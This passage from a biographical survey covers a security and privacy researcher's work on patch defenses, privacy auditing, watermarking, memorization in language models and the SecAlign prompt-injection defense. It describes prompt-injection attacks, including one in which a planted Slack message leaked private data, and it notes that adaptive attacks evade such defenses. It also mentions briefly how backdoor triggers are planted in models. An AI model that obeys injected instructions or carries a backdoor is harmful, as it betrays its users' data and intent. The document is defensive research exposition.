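2. Otherwise, take a mask whose answer differs from the majority. Leave it in place and add each mask in the set as a second one.
3. If every answer with two masks matches the dissenting answer, return it. If not, discard it and go back to step 2 with the next dissenting mask.
4. If no dissenting answer survives, return the majority answer.

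If the first mask hides the patch, the result is an ordinary photograph with a blank square. A dog is usually still recognizable when a second mask covers part of the picture, so the answer stays the same. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it, and the answer is likely to change.

To certify an image, the defender takes a clean copy with a known label and tests every pair of masks. If the classifier is right every time, no patch of the allowed size can make PatchCleanser wrong on that image. The proof checks each way in which it could return an answer:

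- The answers in step 1 cannot all agree on a wrong label, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the correct one.
- A wrong dissenting answer cannot survive step 3, because one of the second masks hides the patch and gives the correct label.
- A wrong majority cannot win in step 4. The mask that hides the patch would then be a dissenter with the correct label, and all its answers in step 3 would agree, so PatchCleanser would already have returned that label.

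On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of the images, it also certified that its answer would stay correct against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, anywhere in the image. The remaining correctly classified images, roughly 22% of the total, had no such proof. Certification requires the correct label, so the 62.1% estimates the defense's overall robustness and does not guarantee the answer for any new photograph.

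The defense increases computing time. With 36 masks, it runs the classifier 36 times on even an easy image, instead of once, and 1,296 times (36 squared) in the worst case. A defender can use fewer masks, but each must then be larger, and hiding more of the picture lowers accuracy. Xiang and colleagues also described a variant whose worst-case number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, but it loses some accuracy on clean images. The defender also has to estimate the patch size in advance, and the certificate does not cover patches larger than that estimate.

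Xiang, Mahloujifar, Mittal and Alexander Valtchanov later applied masking to object detection in ObjectSeeker (2023), a defense against patches meant to hide objects. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) still described PatchCleanser with its original ImageNet figures. Those figures depend on the classifiers of 2021, and a classifier that is more accurate on images with missing parts would raise them without any change to the method.

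### Other Princeton work and the cryptographic line

Other Princeton projects aimed to make model training resistant to attacks. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), written with Vikash Sehwag and others, found on five datasets that adding computer-generated images to the training data can make classifiers considerably more robust to evasion attacks. Images from diffusion models, which create pictures by removing noise step by step, helped most. With Xiangyu Qi and Tinghao Xie, Mahloujifar studied backdoors, in which poisoned training data cause a model to misbehave when an input contains a secret trigger. They worked on both evading existing defenses and detecting poisoned examples. With Ashwinee Panda and others, he worked on SparseFed, a defense against participants in federated learning who send harmful updates.

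Mahloujifar also kept working with Mahmoody, Sanjam Garg and Somesh Jha on problems closer to cryptography. In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues asked how a company could prove that it had trained a model as specified without revealing the model or the data. General-purpose zero-knowledge proofs can do this in theory but take far too long to produce. Garg and colleagues defined what a proof of training must guarantee and combined two existing proof techniques to make producing one more practical. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues addressed the same problem for larger models.

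The group also worked on watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text as the output of a language model. When detection requires a secret key, only the key's holder can check a text. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, designed a watermark that anyone can check with a public key but only the secret key's holder can produce. It hides a digital signature in the text. The model regenerates each short block of words until the block encodes the right part of the signature. Without the public key, nobody can tell the watermarked text from ordinary output. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) called it the first publicly detectable scheme.

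The method needs text that could plausibly have been worded in many ways. A passage such as a recited famous speech leaves little room for a signature, so Fairoze and colleagues used error correction to get through such passages. With blocks of ℓ tokens (words or parts of words) and a signature of s bits, a watermark is guaranteed to survive editing only if a passage of about 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens stays intact. For ten-token blocks and a 256-bit signature, that is 5,140 tokens, or several pages. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Fairoze and others showed in 2025 that a watermark can in principle be publicly detectable, impossible to forge and robust to editing, but that this is not practical until there are sturdier ways to embed information in text.

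## Meta FAIR: privacy leakage, memorization and prompt injection

Mahloujifar worked with Meta researchers before joining the company. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) had two authors from Meta AI, but he listed Princeton as his affiliation. In *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023), he listed Meta AI and added in a footnote that he had done the work at Princeton. He therefore probably moved in 2022 or 2023. His latest dated affiliation, on a conference paper from October 2025, is Meta in Menlo Park.

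He has worked there mainly with Kamalika Chaudhuri, whose team studies privacy and security, and Chuan Guo. Chaudhuri co-wrote nine of the 13 preprints that dblp lists for him from 2024 and 2025, and Guo co-wrote eight.

### What a privacy guarantee means to an attacker

Under differential privacy with parameter ε, one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small failure probability δ. At ε = 4 that factor is about 55, which gives little indication of what an attacker could learn in practice. The 2022 and 2023 papers showed this directly for DP-SGD, the standard way to train neural networks with differential privacy.

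At each training step, DP-SGD picks a random batch of examples and calculates each one's gradient, which shows how to change the model to fit that example better. It shrinks any gradient longer than a set limit, sums the gradients and adds random noise to the total. Both papers assume a strong attacker who sees every noisy sum and knows all the training data except the record in question.

Mahloujifar and colleagues proved that membership inference against DP-SGD is at least as hard as a simple guessing problem. If every batch contains all the data, the attacker does no better than someone who sees one noisy number per step and must decide whether the numbers' true average is 0 or 1. If there are 100 steps and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, averaging the numbers reduces the standard deviation to 1. The best strategy is then to guess "member" if the average is above 0.5, which is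 right 69% of the time. This training run has an ε of about 4.4 (δ = 0.00001). In a similar case with ε = 4, the older way of converting ε into a bound allowed an attacker to be right more than 98% of the time, while the new bound allowed 68%.

A record's contents can be private even when its membership in a dataset is public. For example, everyone may know who uses a social network but not what is in their private photos. Hayes and colleagues therefore studied reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to recover the record itself. They assumed the attacker had already narrowed the record down to a list of equally likely candidates. If the attacker wants the four digits on a license plate in a photo, the list has 10,000 entries.

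If training had left the record out, the noisy sums would contain no information about it, and the attacker would pick the right one of n candidates with probability 1/n. Including the record changes the probabilities of the noisy sums by only a limited amount. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most the highest probability that including the record can give to an event that had probability 1/n without it. In the 100-step example, the chance rises from 10% to at most 39% with ten candidates, and from 0.01% to at most 0.33% with 10,000. A setting that leaves some risk of membership inference can therefore still protect a license plate well.

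Hayes and colleagues also designed an attack that subtracts the known records' gradients from each noisy sum, then chooses the candidate whose gradients best match what remains. On models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs, its success rate was close to the new bound at ε = 1, 10 and 100. At ε = 10 and 100, the best earlier bound was too loose to rule out any success rate.

The risk of reconstruction varied even at the same ε. With ε = 4, 100 steps and ten candidates, the bound on the attack's success rate was about 20% when each batch contained 1% of the data, and the attack succeeded about 15% of the time. When each batch contained 99% of the data, the bound was about 35% and the attack succeeded about 32% of the time. A developer mainly concerned about reconstruction can therefore get more protection at the same ε by changing other training settings. Real attackers usually see only the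 finished model, and an earlier attack limited to that information failed at any reasonable privacy setting. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure for choosing DP-SGD's noise level to meet a target for reconstruction risk.

### Auditing in one run

All these bounds hold only if the software does what the theory describes, so a programming error can make the stated ε false. In a privacy audit, the auditor attacks the training algorithm and calculates the smallest ε that is consistent with the attack's success. If this value is higher than the ε the developer claims, there is a mistake in the code or the proof.

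Early audits required many training runs, which takes too much computation for large models. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, reduced this to one run by testing many records at once. The auditor includes or omits each of a set of test records, called canaries, at random. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries were included and may abstain when unsure.

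*Auditing f-differential privacy in one run* (Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri, 2025) changed both the auditing game and its analysis. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) explains that in this version, the auditor divides the canaries into groups and adds one random member of each group to the training data. The auditor then has to identify which member of each group was added, which amounts to reconstruction from a known set of candidates.

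The analysis uses f-differential privacy, which describes privacy with a curve instead of ε and δ. For each rate of false alarms, the curve gives the lowest rate of misses that any attacker can achieve. The auditor assumes a curve and calculates the maximum probability of that many correct guesses if the algorithm satisfied it. If that probability is very low, the auditor rejects the curve and tries one with a weaker privacy guarantee. The first curve that the auditor can't reject gives the estimate of ε.

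The 100-step example shows why the curve matters. The attacker is right 69% of the time. If δ were zero, an attacker could be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, so 69% would correspond to an ε of 0.8. The actual value is about 4.4 because it reflects rare outputs that almost give the record away but hardly affect average accuracy. An auditor who assumes the curve has the shape produced by Gaussian noise can use the same 69% to work out which curve applies, and gets 4.4. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well that assumption holds. Abstaining also helps to find the revealing cases, but too many abstentions leave too few guesses for a reliable estimate.

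*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) described Steinke and colleagues' audits as loose and credited Mahloujifar's group with improving on them. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which presents an auditing toolkit that includes the group's new method, called that method's results the tightest in the literature. But a month earlier, in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), Xiang, Wang and colleagues had reported a method that outperformed previous ones on several algorithms.

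An audit with many training runs can get as close as desired to the true ε in the worst case. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) notes that one-run audits of some algorithms seem to fall short of this, however many canaries they use. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the need to insert records at random.

### How much does a language model memorize?

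Without differential privacy, there is no such limit on what a model keeps about its training data, so researchers have to measure it. A common test is whether a model can reproduce a training text. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, with Mahloujifar as senior author, argued that this is weak evidence of memorization, because the right prompt can make a model produce almost any text. A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may also have done the arithmetic rather than memorized the answer.

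They defined memorization through compression instead. A text to which a model assigns a higher probability can be stored in fewer bits using that model, so a text with probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ takes 200 bits. To separate memorization from general knowledge, they compared the model with a reference model representing the source of the data, usually a larger model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 200 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs only 150, the trained model has 50 bits of unintended memorization, which is information about its particular training set beyond general knowledge of the source. If the trained model needs more bits than the reference model, its unintended memorization is zero.

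To measure how much a model can memorize, Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences, which have no patterns to learn beyond the sequences themselves. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits, or 11 per token. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They memorized small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total memorized rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters could memorize about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences.

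The ceiling varied with the model's shape, from 2.9 to 3.9 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so models used little of the extra space for memorization. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. An earlier study using a different method estimated about 2 bits per parameter.

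At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold 5.4 billion bits, or about 675 megabytes. This figure is extrapolated from capacity experiments whose largest model was about 75 times smaller. Llama 3, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, would hold about 29 billion bits. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would have about one bit of capacity for every 520 tokens. It could therefore have memorized only a tiny part of its data word for word, though that part could include some complete passages.

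Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text, which can be learned from as well as memorized. Unintended memorization grew until the models reached capacity, then fell as they began to generalize. Performance on new text got worse as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity and improved once the dataset exceeded it. This may explain "double descent", a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again. One theory is that a model at capacity has to save space by storing what many texts have in common. With enough data, the models reproduced training passages no more often than passages they had never seen, so generalization could account for all the training passages they reproduced.

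The same ratio of capacity to data predicted how well membership inference worked. The attack simply labeled a text as training data if the model predicted it unusually well. Morris and colleagues fitted a curve to results from their small models and used it to choose dataset sizes for two larger ones. The table shows the attack's F1 score, which combines the share of training texts it identifies with the share of its "member" guesses that are correct. A score of 0.5 here means random guessing. The first column is the model's capacity, at 3.6 bits per parameter, divided by the number of training examples.

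| Capacity per training example | Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 297 bits | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 73 bits | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 33 bits | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The predictions were accurate at both ends of the curve but off by up to nine points in the middle, where it is steepest. Current language models train on at least 100 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the curve predicts a score of 0.5. This would explain why other researchers had found that membership inference mostly fails on large language models.

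The result applies to an average text, a basic attack and data from which the researchers had carefully removed duplicates. It does not show that an unusual record, or one that appears many times, is safe. Differential privacy, by contrast, covers every record. Membership inference also scored 0.97 in some cases where extraction failed completely and the model reproduced none of its training texts.

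### SecAlign

Outside privacy, Mahloujifar's best-known work at Meta is on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in data a language model reads so that the model obeys them instead of the user. For example, security researchers showed that a message planted in a public Slack channel could make Slack's AI assistant reveal information from a private channel.

*SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) proposed a defense that trains the model further. Sizhe Chen, the first author, worked at both Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, where co-author David Wagner is based. Chen and Wagner had already helped develop StruQ, which trains a model to give the correct answer even when the data contain an injected instruction.

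StruQ stopped simple attacks but often failed against stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues thought they knew why. If a classifier has only a few possible answers, making the right one more likely makes the wrong ones less likely. A language model has so many possible answers that training it toward a good one may barely affect the probability of a particular bad one. SecAlign therefore trains the model on both:

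1. Take an example from a public dataset of instructions and answers, such as a request to translate a sentence into French.
2. Add the instruction from another random example to the end of the sentence, such as a request to name the capital of Peru.
3. Mark the French translation as the desired answer and "Lima" as the undesired one.
4. Train the model to prefer the desired answer.

Both answers are already in the dataset, so nobody has to write or label anything. For step 4, Chen and colleagues used direct preference optimization, a standard method for training models on people's preferences. It minimizes

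−ln σ( β × [ ln(p(good)/p₀(good)) − ln(p(bad)/p₀(bad)) ] )

where p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability before this training, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and β is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the bad answer becomes e²⁰ (about 500 million) times less likely and the good one stays the same, the loss falls to 0.13. The comparison with p₀ keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behavior. Training adjusted less than 0.5% of the model's weights and took about two hours on four graphics processors for a model with 7 billion parameters.

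Chen and colleagues tested five open models. Simple injections succeeded up to 90% of the time on undefended models but never after SecAlign training. The table shows the strongest attack on each model, in which the attacker had full access to the model and searched automatically for effective wording. Usefulness is how often an AI judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model.

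| Model | Usefulness before → after SecAlign | Attack success, no defense | With StruQ | With SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 67% → 69% | 89% | 27% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 85% → 86% | 97% | 45% | 8% |
| Llama-7B | 55% → 56% | 97% | 60% | 14% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% → 73% | 95% | 41% | 1% |
| Llama3-8B | 69% → 69% | 98% | 43% | 9% |

The abstract gives success rates below 10%, which holds for four of the five models. The two models tested on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, lost two to three points, a small drop that the usefulness scores do not reflect. In training, the injected instruction came after the data, and SecAlign worked less well when it came before. On a larger benchmark, attacks on Llama3-8B-Instruct succeeded 11% of the time when the instruction came before the data, compared with 6.5% when it came after.

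When Chen and colleagues asked for rewrites of sentences that were themselves commands, the defended model treated 52% of a sample of 50 as text to rewrite, compared with 16% for the undefended model. The training could have had the opposite effect by teaching the model to ignore any command in its data, even one that the user wants it to translate or edit.

Unlike PatchCleanser, the certified defense Mahloujifar worked on at Princeton, SecAlign has no formal proof of security. The evidence for its protection covers only the attacks used in the tests, and Chen and colleagues warned that new attacks might evade it and that it should not be the only defense. It also requires a clear separation between instructions and data, which many real applications lack. Soon afterward, *May I have your Attention?* (2025) examined SecAlign and reported breaking defenses of its type with stronger attacks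 adapted to the models' internal design.

Chen, Guo, Wagner and Arman Zharmagambetov then built Meta SecAlign, an open 70-billion-parameter model with an improved version of the defense. Mahloujifar is not among its authors. Larger tests showed that the original SecAlign made models considerably less useful, especially as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The new version kept nearly all of the usefulness and resisted attacks better overall, including some tailored to it.

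### Assistants that remember

By 2025 Chaudhuri's team had moved much of its attention from training data to agents. In *Privacy and Security Challenges in AI Agents* (2025), a talk that does not mention Mahloujifar, Chaudhuri explained that an agent with access to someone's email should use only the sensitive information that a task requires. For example, an agent may need a Social Security number to file taxes but not to claim travel expenses. In the team's tests, agents often disclosed irrelevant private information, and written instructions did little to prevent it. Prompt injections often distracted agents from their task, but the agents were not competent enough to complete the attacker's goal. Chaudhuri called this "security by incompetence", a protection that better agents would lose.

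Mahloujifar worked on a related problem in CIMemories (November 2025), written with Niloofar Mireshghallah, Chaudhuri and four others. CIMemories is a benchmark of contextual integrity for language models that remember users between conversations. Contextual integrity is the principle that information should be shared only in ways that fit the setting in which someone disclosed it. For example, an assistant that knows about a user's illness might properly mention it in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord. Differential privacy does not address this problem, because the assistant is supposed to know the information and has to judge when to use it.

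Mahloujifar's latest paper in dblp's January 2026 record is Privacy Blur (December 2025), on the privacy and usefulness of image data prepared for release. On his web page, he describes his interests as the security and privacy of machine learning and their connection to the foundations of cryptography. He takes no position there on the wider risks of AI, and the positions in his papers concern specific attacks, defenses and ways of measuring them.
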